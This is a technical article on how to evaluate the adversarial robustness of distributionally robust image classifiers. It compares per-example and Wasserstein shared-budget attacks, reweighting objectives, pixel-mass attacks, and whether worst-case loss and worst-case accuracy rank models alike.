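# Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Distributionally Robust Models

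## What distributionally robust training aims at and how robustness is scored

Distributionally robust training fits a machine-learning model so that its loss stays low on every data distribution within a set distance of the training data. The approach comes from operations research and statistics. Around 2017, image-classification researchers adopted it as a defence against adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that make a model give a wrong answer.

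Researchers usually measure a model's robustness by attacking one test image at a time, with the same limit on the change to every image. Distributionally robust training instead assumes an adversary with a single budget for the whole data set, who may use most of it on a few images and almost none on the rest. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) noted this mismatch in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*. As far as they knew, even the papers that justified their training by distributional attacks tested their models with attacks on single images.

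The score can depend heavily on the choice of attack. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) attacked a pretrained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 84.59% of the unaltered images correctly. The attack budget was 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The lowest accuracy they found was 55.54% when the budget capped the change to each image, 25.19% when it capped the root mean square of the changes across the test set, and 12.89% when it capped their plain average.

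### Adversarial examples, accuracy and loss

An image classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), describes an adversarial example as an altered copy of an existing data point, designed to mislead a model into a wrong prediction. In images, the alteration is often too small for a person to see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the network, including its weights, and can compute which small change to the pixels raises the loss fastest. A black-box attacker can use only the network's outputs.

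What counts as a small change depends on the ground norm, which measures how far a single input has moved. Under the largest-pixel-change norm, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The Euclidean norm adds up squared changes over all pixels, so a few pixels can change a lot if the others barely change.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy that any permitted attack could cause, so it depends on which attacks the evaluator permits. If each image may change by at most ε, independently of the others, an image counts as robust only when the model gives the right label everywhere within distance ε of it. Attacks under this rule are per-example attacks, which many papers call "pointwise". The field's common benchmarks use per-example attacks. *Does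 simple trump complex?* (2025) describes AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, as the standard benchmark, and RobustBench as the framework that uses it to compare defences.

Accuracy is awkward to optimise directly. A tiny change to the weights or the pixels almost never changes the count of errors, so the count offers no gradient to follow. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, most often cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1,\dots,z_m$ into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label $y$:

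$$\mathrm{CE}(z,y) = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The loss is about 0.11 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in a correct answer, and it grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a wrong one. Low average loss usually goes with high accuracy but does not guarantee it.

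### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on one distribution, in practice the training sample. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst average loss over a family of distributions, called the ambiguity set. Early work defined this set by moments such as the mean and variance. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, very different distributions can share the same moments, so such a set always includes implausible distributions. A ball of distributions around the training sample is easier to control, since its radius can be shrunk until only the sample remains.

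Defining the ball requires a distance between distributions. Distances in the f-divergence family in effect only reweight the examples already in the sample, so they are useless against an attacker who creates new images by editing pixels. The Wasserstein distance allows for new images, which is one reason Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) built their training method on it in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*.

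The usual picture is of a pile of earth. One distribution is the pile as it stands, the other is the pile as it should be, and the distance is the least cost of reshaping one into the other. A transport plan π lists how much weight goes from each original point $z$ to each destination $z'$. With $d$ for the distance that a unit of weight travels, the Wasserstein distance of order p is

$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\inf_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

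where the infimum runs over all plans that turn P into Q. At order infinity the largest distance that any weight travels takes the place of the average.

A two-image example shows what the order does. Suppose the test set holds a cat and a truck, each with weight one half, and an attacker changes the cat by 1/255 and the truck by 7/255. The attack moves the distribution by the average change, 4/255, at order 1; by the root mean square, $\sqrt{(1+49)/2}/255 = 5/255$, at order 2; and by the largest change, 7/255, at order infinity. Under a budget of 5/255, the attack is inside the ball at orders 1 and 2 but outside it at order infinity.

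One loophole remains. A data point is an image together with its label, and an attacker who could change labels would have no need to touch a pixel: relabelling the cat as a truck already produces an error. The usual remedy is to put an infinite price on any such move:

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \begin{cases}\lVert x-x'\rVert & \text{if } y=y',\\ \infty & \text{if } y\neq y'.\end{cases}$$

Sinha and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, and Le and colleagues all use a cost of this form. Since no weight moves between labels, every distribution in the ball has the same proportion of cats and trucks as the original sample. Training on this ball therefore prepares a model for altered images within each class but not for a higher proportion of trucks, a limitation that the phrase "distribution shift" tends to obscure.

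### A fixed radius or a fixed price

Write θ for the model's weights and ℓ for its loss. The constrained form of the training objective fixes a radius ε and minimises the worst average loss inside the ball:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

For deep networks Sinha and colleagues consider this intractable at an arbitrary radius. The inner problem couples all the images, because whatever the attacker spends on one is no longer available for another. They replace the cap by a price. The attacker may move any image any distance but pays γ for each unit of transport cost $c$, which they usually take to be the squared distance:

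$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{\ell(\theta;x',y) - \gamma\, c(x',x)\big\}\Big].$$

The problem can now be solved separately for each image. Training draws an example, uses gradient ascent (15 steps in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues) to look for the altered image that maximizes the loss minus a penalty for the change, and then updates the weights on that image. If the loss is smooth in the input and γ is large enough, this objective is strongly concave, so it has a single peak that gradient ascent finds quickly. Finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, whose response has a kink at zero, so the method calls for smooth activation functions. The guarantee covers only small to moderate robustness. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that with a low γ the method becomes a heuristic, like competing methods.

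The penalised form does not let one choose the radius before training. One can measure it afterwards by averaging the transport cost of the attacker's moves at the given γ. The distribution that those moves produce is also the worst one for the finished model within a ball of that radius, because any distribution in the ball with a higher loss would also have scored higher in the penalised problem. But the measured radius depends on the trained weights as well as on γ. Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, note that no closed-form rule gives the right penalty for a desired radius ε.

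The radius ρ that Sinha and colleagues report bounds the average squared distance, without the final root in the formula for $W_p$ above, so the matching order-2 budget is $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\rho}$. They took this root themselves when they chose budgets for the competing methods in their experiments. If a model was trained with a ρ of 0.01, the matching ε is 0.1, and an evaluator who uses an ε of 0.01 tests it at a tenth of its training budget.

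### Order infinity and the balls around it

Set p to infinity in the constrained objective and it turns into

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sup_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x',y)\Big],$$

which is ordinary adversarial training, the standard defence against per-example attacks. The reason is simple enough. A distribution lies within order-infinity distance ε of the sample when no weight has to travel farther than ε to produce it, and under that rule the attacker can do no better than pick the worst point in each image's own neighbourhood. Saving on one image buys nothing on another. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) contains the measure-theoretic version for errors: the largest probability that the ball can put on an error region equals the original probability of lying within ε of that region, and a map that moves every point by at most ε attains it.

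Staib and Jegelka prove that, for a fixed model, the same ε and any finite order p, the worst average loss over an order-p Wasserstein ball is at least as large as the average per-example worst loss. Suppose the per-example attacker moves every image to its worst point within ε. The p-th power of each distance moved is at most $\varepsilon^p$, and so is the average of these powers. Taking the p-th root shows that the Wasserstein distance between the original and perturbed distributions is at most ε, so the perturbed distribution lies in the order-p ball. The distributional attacker can therefore choose this distribution, and may find one with a higher average loss.

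The proof works for any loss, including the plain count of errors, so it carries over to accuracy. The same reasoning also ranks the finite orders, because a plain average never exceeds a root mean square. With one ground norm and one ε throughout, and with $A_p$ for robust accuracy at order p,

$$A_1 \le A_2 \le A_\infty \le \text{clean accuracy}.$$

Suppose the model classifies both the cat and the truck correctly, but a change of 1/255 is enough to make it misclassify the cat and a change of 7/255 is enough for the truck. With a budget of 5/255, a per-example attack succeeds only on the cat, so robust accuracy is 50%. An order-2 attacker with the same budget succeeds on both, which lowers robust accuracy to 0%, because it can use the budget left over from the cat on the truck. Bai and colleagues explain the advantage in general the same way, noting that images near the decision boundary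 need only a slight change, which leaves more of the budget for images farther away.

Staib and Jegelka also observed in experiments that the finite orders approach the infinite one. They trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at orders 2, 3, 4 and 7 with a budget of 0.1, and recorded how much of the budget each training image received. As the order rose, these amounts clustered around 0.1, and the models' test error under attack moved closer to that of an ordinary adversarially trained network.

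The containment holds only at equal radius and in the same ground norm. An order-2 accuracy at a small ε may well exceed a per-example accuracy at a large one, and a model trained with a penalty has no ε until someone measures it. Containment also does not imply that distributionally robust training gives the best score on a per-example test. A model's worst loss over the order-2 ball is an upper bound on its per-example worst loss, but another model trained only for the per-example test may do better on it.

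Early experiments on MNIST gave mixed results. Sinha and colleagues found that their model was more robust than adversarially trained ones under per-example attacks too small to notice, but less robust under large ones. Staib and Jegelka found that a network trained on iterated per-example attacks beat all the distributionally robust ones. They suggested that the distributional training may have stopped short of its optimum, or that robustness to a stronger adversary may come with higher per-example loss. A per-example test cannot distinguish these explanations, because both would lower the score. A distributional attack on the same networks would at least have shown whether the distributionally trained ones had gained robustness to such attacks.

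### Which way the evidence points

Robust accuracy is a model's minimum accuracy over infinitely many distributions, and an attack produces only one of them. The accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound. On the ResNet-18 described earlier, Le and colleagues tried six ways of searching for bad inputs under the per-example limit of 8/255, and the resulting accuracies ranged from 62.28% down to 55.54%. All six are upper bounds on the model's robust accuracy, but the other five add no information once the lowest is known.

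A certificate is a proof that no permitted attack can lower a model's accuracy, or raise its loss, beyond a stated limit. If an attack reduces a model's accuracy to 55% and a certificate guarantees at least 40%, its worst-case accuracy under permitted attacks is between 40% and 55%.

With losses the directions swap, since a high loss is the bad outcome. Sinha and colleagues put the pieces into one chain for a test set of n images, at any ρ and γ:

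$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_{c(x',x_i)\le\rho}\ell(\theta;x',y_i)\;\le\; \sup_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\; \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(x_i,y_i).$$

Here P is the test sample, $W_c$ is the least average transport cost, and $\phi_\gamma$ is the inner supremum of the penalised objective. The left-hand term is the per-example worst loss, the middle term is the distributional worst loss, and the right-hand term is the certificate, which follows from a duality formula. A per-example attack finds a loss no greater than the left-hand term. The right-hand term is a certificate only if the computation reaches the supremum inside $\phi_\gamma$. A search that stops early underestimates $\phi_\gamma$, so the computed value may not be an upper bound.

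Every per-example attack at budget ε is also an allowed order-2 attack at the same ε, so the accuracy it leaves is an upper bound on order-2 robust accuracy. This bound is often very loose: for the ResNet-18 it is 55.54%, while a distributional attack reduced accuracy to 25.19%. An order-2 guarantee also covers every per-example attack of the same budget, but a per-example guarantee at a single ε does not imply any guarantee at order 2. The certified images might all lie barely farther than ε from an error, in which case the shared budget would be enough to break nearly all of them.

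The 30-point gap between 55.54% and 25.19% is the difference of two upper estimates, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true gap. A stronger distributional attack would widen the measured gap, and a stronger per-example attack would narrow it. The result does establish that the network's order-2 robust accuracy on those test images at 8/255 is no higher than 25.19%.

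## Matching the attack to the training objective

The evaluator first decides what the adversary can change, usually based on the training objective. Papers use the words "distributional" and "Wasserstein" for objectives that give the adversary quite different powers. Depending on the objective, the adversary can edit inputs within one budget shared across the data set, edit each input up to its own limit, or change only how often each input appears. A robustness score measured against the wrong adversary may be poor evidence of whether the training worked.

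| Training objective | What the adversary may change | Fitting test |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein ball of finite order, with a fixed radius or a price | Inputs, under a budget shared across the data set | Distributional attack with the same order, ground norm and budget |
| Wasserstein ball of order infinity (ordinary adversarial training) | Each input, by at most ε | Per-example attack at ε |
| Divergence ball around the sample | How much each existing example counts | Accuracy on groups that might become more common |
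| Worst case over named groups | How much each group counts | Worst-group accuracy |
| Learned distribution of perturbations around each input | Each input, by at most ε | Several different per-example attacks at ε |
| Pixel-mass budget for each image | Where the brightness sits within each image | Per-example pixel-mass attack |

A mismatched test can be worth running in addition to the matched one. For a model trained over an order-2 ball, a per-example attack lets evaluators compare it with the many models that have only per-example scores. The distributional attack is still necessary because the per-example attack gives only a loose bound on order-2 robust accuracy.

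### Budgets shared across the data set

An attack on a model trained over a Wasserstein ball of finite order must use the same order, ground norm and budget as the training. Bai and colleagues suggest interpreting the order as flexibility between images and the ground norm as flexibility between pixels.

A budget set in one norm cannot be reused in the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/255 moves the image by 8/255 in the largest-change norm and by $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255\approx 1.74$ in the Euclidean norm. A model trained with a penalty on squared Euclidean distance should therefore be tested with an order-2 attack in the Euclidean norm, at the radius that its trainers measured after training.

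The distributional attacks with the most published results do not yet meet this standard, because the models they targeted had a different training objective. Le and colleagues took all 18 of their models from RobustBench, and Bai and colleagues also used networks from there. The designers of these networks presumably had RobustBench's per-example attacks in mind. The low order-2 scores show how per-example defences perform against a shared budget. Determining whether training over a Wasserstein ball would have helped requires running the same attacks on models trained that way. Bai and colleagues sketch two such training methods but leave their evaluation to future work.

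### Objectives that only reweight examples

Another family of objectives leaves every input untouched and lets the adversary change how much each one counts. Write r for the factor by which the adversary multiplies an example's weight. The factors must average 1, and an f-divergence limits how unequal they may be:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f(r)]\le\delta,\qquad f \text{ convex},\quad f(1)=0.$$

$f(r)=r\log r$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(r)=(r-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α instead caps r directly, so that no example counts for more than 1/α times its original weight. The worst case is then the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest loss.

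It seems natural to test such a model by computing its worst-case error over the same ball. But Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that this number depends only on the ordinary error rate. With the count of errors as the loss, every example has a loss of either 0 or 1. Suppose the adversary gives different factors to two misclassified examples. Replacing both factors by their average leaves the total weight on errors unchanged, and because f is convex it cannot increase the divergence. The same goes for correctly classified examples. The adversary therefore needs only two factors, $r_1$ for errors and $r_0$ for correct answers, and with e for the ordinary error rate its problem becomes

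$$\max_{r_0,r_1\ge 0}\; e\,r_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad e\,r_1+(1-e)\,r_0=1,\quad e f(r_1)+(1-e)f(r_0)\le\delta.$$

The worst-case error depends on the model only through its error rate $e$. At a KL radius of 0.05, the adversary can raise the weight of errors to $r_1\approx 2.07$ for any model with a 10% error rate, which lowers the weight of correct predictions to $r_0\approx 0.88$. The worst-case error is then 0.1 × 2.07, or about 20.7%. For the chi-square divergence, it is $e+\sqrt{\delta e(1-e)}$ as long as $r_0$ stays positive, which gives 16.7% at the same radius. For CVaR over the worst fifth of the examples, it is 50%, since errors make up half of that fifth.

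Hu and colleagues also proved that the worst-case error rate rises with the ordinary error rate until the worst-case rate reaches 100%. Ranking models by worst-case error therefore gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary test error, so reporting both is redundant.

The theorem concerns the number of errors. With cross-entropy, two models with the same error rate can have different worst cases, because some examples have much larger losses than others. Hu and colleagues argue that this does not help a classifier much. For models with a single output score, they showed that a solution of the reweighted training problem also solves an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss, which penalizes badly misclassified examples more. Steeper losses are more sensitive to outliers. In their comparison, with linear models and a KL radius of 0.5, reweighting single examples gave a higher average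 test error than ordinary training on all eight data sets, although the difference on one was only 0.1 points.

Worst-group accuracy avoids the problem because it ties the weights of many examples together. Suppose 10% of the test images show night scenes. One model has a 10% error rate both by day and by night, and another has a 6% error rate by day and 46% by night, which also averages 10%. The KL number is 20.7% for both models, because an adversary that can reweight single examples puts more weight on the errors wherever they occur. An adversary that has to reweight all night images together can raise the error only if the model does worse at night than by day. The worst-group error rates are therefore 10% and 46%, a difference that matters to anyone who plans to use the camera at night.

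Hu and colleagues proposed a softer measure on the same principle, in which the adversary reweights whole groups within a divergence ball. For the chi-square divergence and a small radius it equals

$$R+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,(R_z-R)^2},$$

where R is the overall error rate, $R_z$ the error rate in group z and p(z) that group's share of the data. At a radius of 0.05, the model with equal error rates stays at 10% and the other one rises to about 12.7%. Training for this kind of shift can work, at a cost. On a data set of letters, with classes as groups and a KL radius of 0.5, ordinary training gave a test error of 14.3% and a worst-case group-weighted error of 36.6%, while group-weighted training gave 19.3% and 22.5%. On a set of satellite images it raised the ordinary error from 25.2% to 32.2% and left the worst case where it was.

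This depends on naming the right groups. Hu and colleagues suggest defining them by class label, finer categories within a class, or the time and place of data collection. Small groups also give noisy estimates. With 100 night images, an error rate of 46% has a standard error of about 5 points, so it makes sense to report each group's size along with its accuracy.

A pixel attack on a model trained by reweighting tests a property outside the training objective, since reweighting creates no new images. A low score shows that the model is vulnerable to pixel attacks, as expected of any network without adversarial training. Le and colleagues attacked such a network, which had a clean accuracy of 94.78%, and three of their five searches reduced its accuracy to 0% under a per-example limit of 8/255. So a fall to 0% in a reweighted model is not evidence that reweighting failed. A high score would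 be interesting, but it would not show that the model can handle more night images. If the application faces both threats, the evaluator can run the pixel attack separately within each group and report the lowest score.

### Limits on each input, despite the name

Adversarial distributional training sounds like training over a ball of distributions, but its limit applies to each input. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, replace the single worst perturbation of an image by a probability distribution $q_i$ over perturbations u, none of which may change any pixel by more than ε:

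$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{q_i}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{u\sim q_i}\big[\ell(\theta;x_i+u,y_i)\big]+\lambda H(q_i)\Big\}.$$

H is the entropy of the distribution, which is high when the perturbations are spread out, and λ sets how much it counts. Without the entropy term, the method would reduce to ordinary adversarial training. An average loss over many perturbations cannot exceed the largest loss among them, so the $q_i$ that maximizes the average would put all its probability on the worst perturbation.

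In the simplest version, training learns a mean and a spread for every pixel value of every image. It draws Gaussian noise with that mean and spread, maps it to between −1 and 1 with the tanh function and multiplies it by ε, so every sample stays within the limit. Gradient ascent adjusts the means and spreads, and then a training step updates the network's weights on the perturbed images. Faster versions use a second network to produce the perturbations.

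Training against one attack can leave a model weak against other attacks under the same limit, and this motivated Dong and colleagues' approach. They mention defences trained on single-step attacks that later failed against multi-step ones. The learned distributions produced more varied perturbations than a standard gradient attack restarted from random points. Across 100 test images, the average Euclidean distance between perturbations was 1.95, compared with 1.56 for the gradient attack. The two sets of perturbations were about equally damaging.

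Since no image moves farther than ε, every distribution that this adversary can produce lies in the order-infinity ball. The appropriate test is therefore a per-example attack at the same ε. Several attacks that search in different ways would be better, because the method is meant to make models resist unfamiliar attacks. AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, is suitable. Sampling from the learned distributions would be a poor substitute, because the entropy term is designed to pull them away from the worst case. A shared-budget attack at the same ε would test the model against a stronger adversary than the one used in training.

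The phrase "Wasserstein adversarial examples" causes a different confusion. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, apply the Wasserstein distance inside a single image. They scale the image so that its pixel values add up to 1. The distance between two images is then the least total movement of brightness needed to turn one into the other, counting both how much moves and how far. A radius of 0.1 allows the attacker to move 10% of the brightness by one pixel.

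This distance ranks changes quite differently from the usual norms. Shifting a high-contrast picture one pixel to the right counts as a small change because all the brightness moves by a single step, though individual pixels may flip from black to white. Slightly greying the whole picture changes each pixel very little, but it may require moving brightness halfway across the image. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, a pixel-mass attack at radius 0.1 cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. The same attack reduced accuracy only from 66% to 61% for a network with certified training against small pixel changes. A network trained against the pixel-mass attack itself had 76% accuracy under attack and 80.7% on clean images.

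The attacks in these experiments are per-example because each image has its own radius. Wong and colleagues contrast this with the approach of Sinha and colleagues, who perturb the data distribution. The right test for a model trained this way is a pixel-mass attack at the same radius, preferably a newer one. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) traces part of the original attack's weakness to its steps, which follow pixel values even though the budget limits the movement of brightness, and tests a stronger version on Wong and colleagues' trained network. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reformulates the search and extends it to ImageNet. The 76% figure is therefore best read as an early upper estimate.

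An evaluator could in principle combine the two uses of the distance by measuring the change to each image by how much brightness is moved, and letting the whole test set share one budget for that change. This would be a distributional attack with an unusual ground distance, suitable only for a model trained over the matching ball.

### Which situation each budget describes

An attack that matches the training objective shows whether training achieved its aim, but not whether that aim resembles the conditions in which the model will be used.

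A per-input limit describes an attacker whose every input must pass a check. If a moderator looks at every uploaded picture, each one must look harmless, and a very subtle change to one picture does not make a crude change to another harder to detect. A fixed pixel norm is still an idealisation. Wong and colleagues point to printed glasses that fool face recognition and graffiti that fools traffic-sign classifiers, where the attackers do not try to keep the change invisible.

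A shared budget fits an attacker who controls many inputs at once and whose costs or risk of detection depend on the total change, as they would if a monitor tracked only the average distortion in a batch. The attacker must also know which images lie close to an error, so Bai and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of both the network and the data distribution. Such attackers are probably rare. Most would want particular inputs to fail, so the result under a per-example budget seems a better guide to the security of a deployed classifier.

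The statistical case for shared budgets is better. A test set is a sample from a population whose distribution lies at an unknown distance from it. If the order-p distance between them is at most ε, then the lowest accuracy in the ball of radius ε around the sample is also a lower bound on accuracy in the population. This argument doesn't require each image to have a partner within a fixed distance, so a finite order is the natural choice. Bai and colleagues combine this bound with results on how fast samples approach their population to derive guarantees for unseen data.

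The size of the ball is hard to justify by sampling error. For data in d dimensions, the general guarantee on the distance between a sample of N points and its population shrinks only like $N^{-1/d}$ when d is large. With 10,000 images and 3,072 dimensions, that factor is 0.997, so the sample size barely tightens the guarantee. The true distance is probably shorter, because natural images occupy a much smaller part of the space. But a budget such as 8/255 comes from the convention for per-example attacks, not from an estimate of sampling error.

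Natural shift is even harder to classify. If the mix of cases changes, with more night scenes or more trucks, group accuracies describe the shift, and a Wasserstein ball that forbids label changes misses part of it. If the images themselves change, the Wasserstein ball is the right kind of set, but the change may not fit inside it. For example, pointing a camera one pixel farther left is a small change when measured by how much brightness moves and how far, but a very large one when measured by the largest change in any pixel, if the image has sharp edges. A new lens or different weather also alters all images in a similar way, whereas the adversary picks the change that hurts each image most. Worst-case accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any shift inside the ball. If samples of the shifted data are available, such as photographs from the new camera, testing on them is more direct.

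### Doubtful labels and how to answer the objection

The most serious objection to shared budgets is that they let the attacker change a few images so much that their labels no longer fit. The transport cost prevents the attacker from relabeling a cat as a truck, but the attacker can still alter the image until the cat looks like a truck. If the model then answers "truck", the evaluation counts an error, although most people would consider the answer correct.

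Moving a share s of the test set by a distance D uses $sD^p$ of the attacker's budget of $\varepsilon^p$, so the attacker can move at most a share $s=(\varepsilon/D)^p$. No pixel is more than half the brightness range away from mid-grey, so a distance of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into a blank grey square. With ε at 8/255, an attacker can blank out 6.3% of the images at order 1 and 0.4% at order 2. This limits even a perfect classifier to 93.7% and 99.6% accuracy, respectively. The objection is therefore correct in principle, and it is much stronger at order 1 than at order 2.

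Changes beyond the usual per-example limit of 8 brightness steps explain little of the accuracy drops that Le and colleagues measured. Their search takes at most 16 steps of ε/4 from the original image, so with ε at 8/255 no image can change by more than 32/255, or 32 brightness steps. It reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to 25.19% at order 2 and 12.89% at order 1. At order 2 the attack turned 59.4% of the test weight from correct to wrong, and the budget allows a root-mean-square change of at most $8/\sqrt{0.594}\approx 10.4$ brightness steps over that weight. At order 1 it turned 71.7%, with an average change of at most 11.2 steps. The typical image it turned therefore changed only slightly more than the usual limit permits. Some doubt remains about images that changed by nearly 32 steps, which is an eighth of the brightness range and easy to see. By the same arithmetic, they can make up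 at most a sixteenth of the test weight at order 2, but up to a quarter at order 1.

An evaluator can address the objection more directly by capping the change to each image. The attack must then satisfy the shared budget and keep every image within a distance κ of its original. When κ equals ε, the cap makes the shared budget redundant and the result is per-example robust accuracy. As κ grows, the result falls towards the uncapped distributional value. Reporting accuracy at κ = ε, 2ε and 4ε would show how much of the damage depends on large changes. Any capped attack also satisfies the uncapped constraint, so accuracy under it is still an upper bound on the robust accuracy that the training objective concerns, though a looser one.

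Even with a cap, how the attacker distributes the budget still matters. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) studies the same two limits within a single image, with a total budget for all pixels and a local cap. Directing the same total budget towards the pixels the model was most sensitive to raised attack success by 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points over matched baselines, across ten combinations of model and data set. This is only an analogy for budgets shared across images, but it suggests that a capped evaluation still needs a careful search for the best allocation.

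The evaluator should base the choice of κ on human judgment, which can be tested by showing the most heavily changed images to people who have not seen the originals and asking for a label. If their labels no longer match the original ones for images that carry, for example, 3% of the test weight, counting those images as correct would raise an accuracy of 25.19% to 28.19%. This correction favors the model, because an attacker barred from using those images could use the saved budget on others. It is better to remove them from the allowed moves and run the attack again. In either case, the evaluator should publish the distribution of the distances moved, for example the median, the 95th percentile and the maximum over the moved weight, so that readers who would set a different limit can judge how much of the result depends on images they would reject.

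## Choosing between worst-case loss and worst-case accuracy

After deciding what the attacker may do, the evaluator still has to choose what to measure. Training minimises a worst-case surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, but the people who use a classifier care about how often it is wrong. The evaluator can compute the worst case of either quantity over the same ambiguity set. One model can be more robust than another by one measure and less robust by the other, even if the evaluator computes both exactly.

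### How a correct answer can cost more than an error

Suppose two ten-class classifiers each give the same scores to every input, so attacks on the inputs have no effect. The first gives the correct class a score of 0.01 and the other nine a score of 0. Its prediction is correct, but it assigns the correct class a probability of only about 0.10, so its cross-entropy is 2.29, just under log 10 ≈ 2.30. The second gives the correct class a score of 0, one other class 0.01 and the remaining eight −10. Its prediction is wrong, but it assigns the correct class a probability of almost one half, so its cross-entropy is 0.70, just above log 2 ≈ 0.69. On data with this label, the first classifier has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second has 0%, but the second's worst-case loss is less than a third of the first's.

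Cross-entropy also depends on the scale of the scores, which has no effect on predictions. Suppose a two-class model is right by a score difference of 1 on 90% of the inputs and wrong by the same difference on the other 10%. Its average cross-entropy is 0.41. Multiplying all its scores by ten raises that to 1.00 without changing any prediction, on clean or attacked inputs. Two research groups could therefore publish different worst-case losses for classifiers that make identical predictions.

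### Two theorems about ranking

Le and colleagues asked which losses avoid the problem altogether. They call a loss aligned, in effect, if ranking any two models by worst-case loss always gives the same order as ranking them by worst-case error, whatever the data and the budget. Their first theorem states that this happens only if the loss has the form

$$\ell(y,s)=b_y+a\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{the scores } s \text{ give a wrong answer for label } y],\qquad a>0.$$

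The loss has to be the error count, up to a positive factor $a$ and a constant $b_y$ for each label. This holds for every Wasserstein order from 1 to infinity.

Such a loss works because the attacker cannot change labels, which means the constants add the same total to the loss of every distribution in the ball. The worst-case loss is then that total plus $a$ times the worst-case error, so ranking models by worst-case loss gives the same order as ranking them by worst-case error.

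Conversely, for loss to always rank models in the same order as accuracy, all correct answers for a label must have the same loss. Otherwise, a model with no errors can have a higher loss than a model with some. For example, a model that answers 90% of the inputs correctly with a loss of 0.01 each and gets the other 10% wrong with a loss of 2.30 each has an average loss of 0.24. A model that answers everything correctly but gives the right label a probability of only 0.6 has an average loss of 0.51. Similar constructions show that all errors for a label must have the same loss, and that an error must add the same amount for every label. If errors on trucks add more loss than errors on cats, a model with fewer errors can still have the higher loss because its errors are all on trucks.

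The argument so far does not involve an attacker, and the condition is the same for ordinary average loss. To extend the argument to worst cases, the proof places the data points far apart and keeps each model's scores constant in a wide region around each point. An attacker with a limited budget can then change the scores by almost nothing. Pixel values have a limited range, so images cannot be arbitrarily far apart, but Le and colleagues show that one can shrink the budget instead. For bounded inputs, the proof therefore guarantees a disagreement at some budget, but not necessarily at 8/255.

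The second theorem concerns how bad the disagreement can get. It applies to any loss for which

$$\inf_{\text{correct}}\ell \;<\; \inf_{\text{wrong}}\ell \;\le\; \sup_{\text{correct}}\ell .$$

The condition is that the lowest possible loss on a correct answer is less than the lowest possible loss on an error, which is in turn no greater than the highest possible loss on a correct answer. For cross-entropy with K classes, these three values are 0, log 2 and log K. When the condition holds, then at any budget there are data and two models for which the model with the lower worst-case loss has a robust error as close to one as desired, while the other has a robust error of zero.

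At order 2, the construction uses a single image as the data. A hesitant model gives the right answer everywhere, but with the nearly equal scores from the ten-class example, so its worst-case loss is 2.29. A brittle model is right and very confident everywhere except at one altered image, slightly more than ε away at a distance of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{0.99}$, where it is narrowly wrong with a loss of 0.70. Moving a share $s$ of the weight there uses $s\,\varepsilon^2/0.99$ of the attacker's budget of $\varepsilon^2$, so the attacker can move 99% of it. The brittle model's worst-case error is therefore 99%, and its worst-case loss is about 0.69. At order infinity, the attacker cannot move any weight farther than ε, so the construction uses two images, with 99% and 1% of the weight, and places the error within reach of only the first.

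The condition also covers the margin loss, which is the highest rival score minus the score of the correct class. This loss is negative for correct answers and has no lower limit, so a huge lead on a few images can offset errors on all the others. For example, a model with a margin loss of −100 on 1% of the weight and 0.01 on the rest is wrong on 99% of the weight, but its average loss is −0.99. A model that is always right by 0.01 has a worse average, −0.01. Le and colleagues also verify the condition for the two-class hinge, logistic and exponential losses, and for the DLR loss, a rescaled margin.

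### How much the theorems imply about trained networks

Both theorems show only what can happen. They allow any scoring function, including one that is wrong at exactly one point in space, and the data can be chosen to suit the result. They don't establish how often worst-case loss misranks the networks that people actually train.

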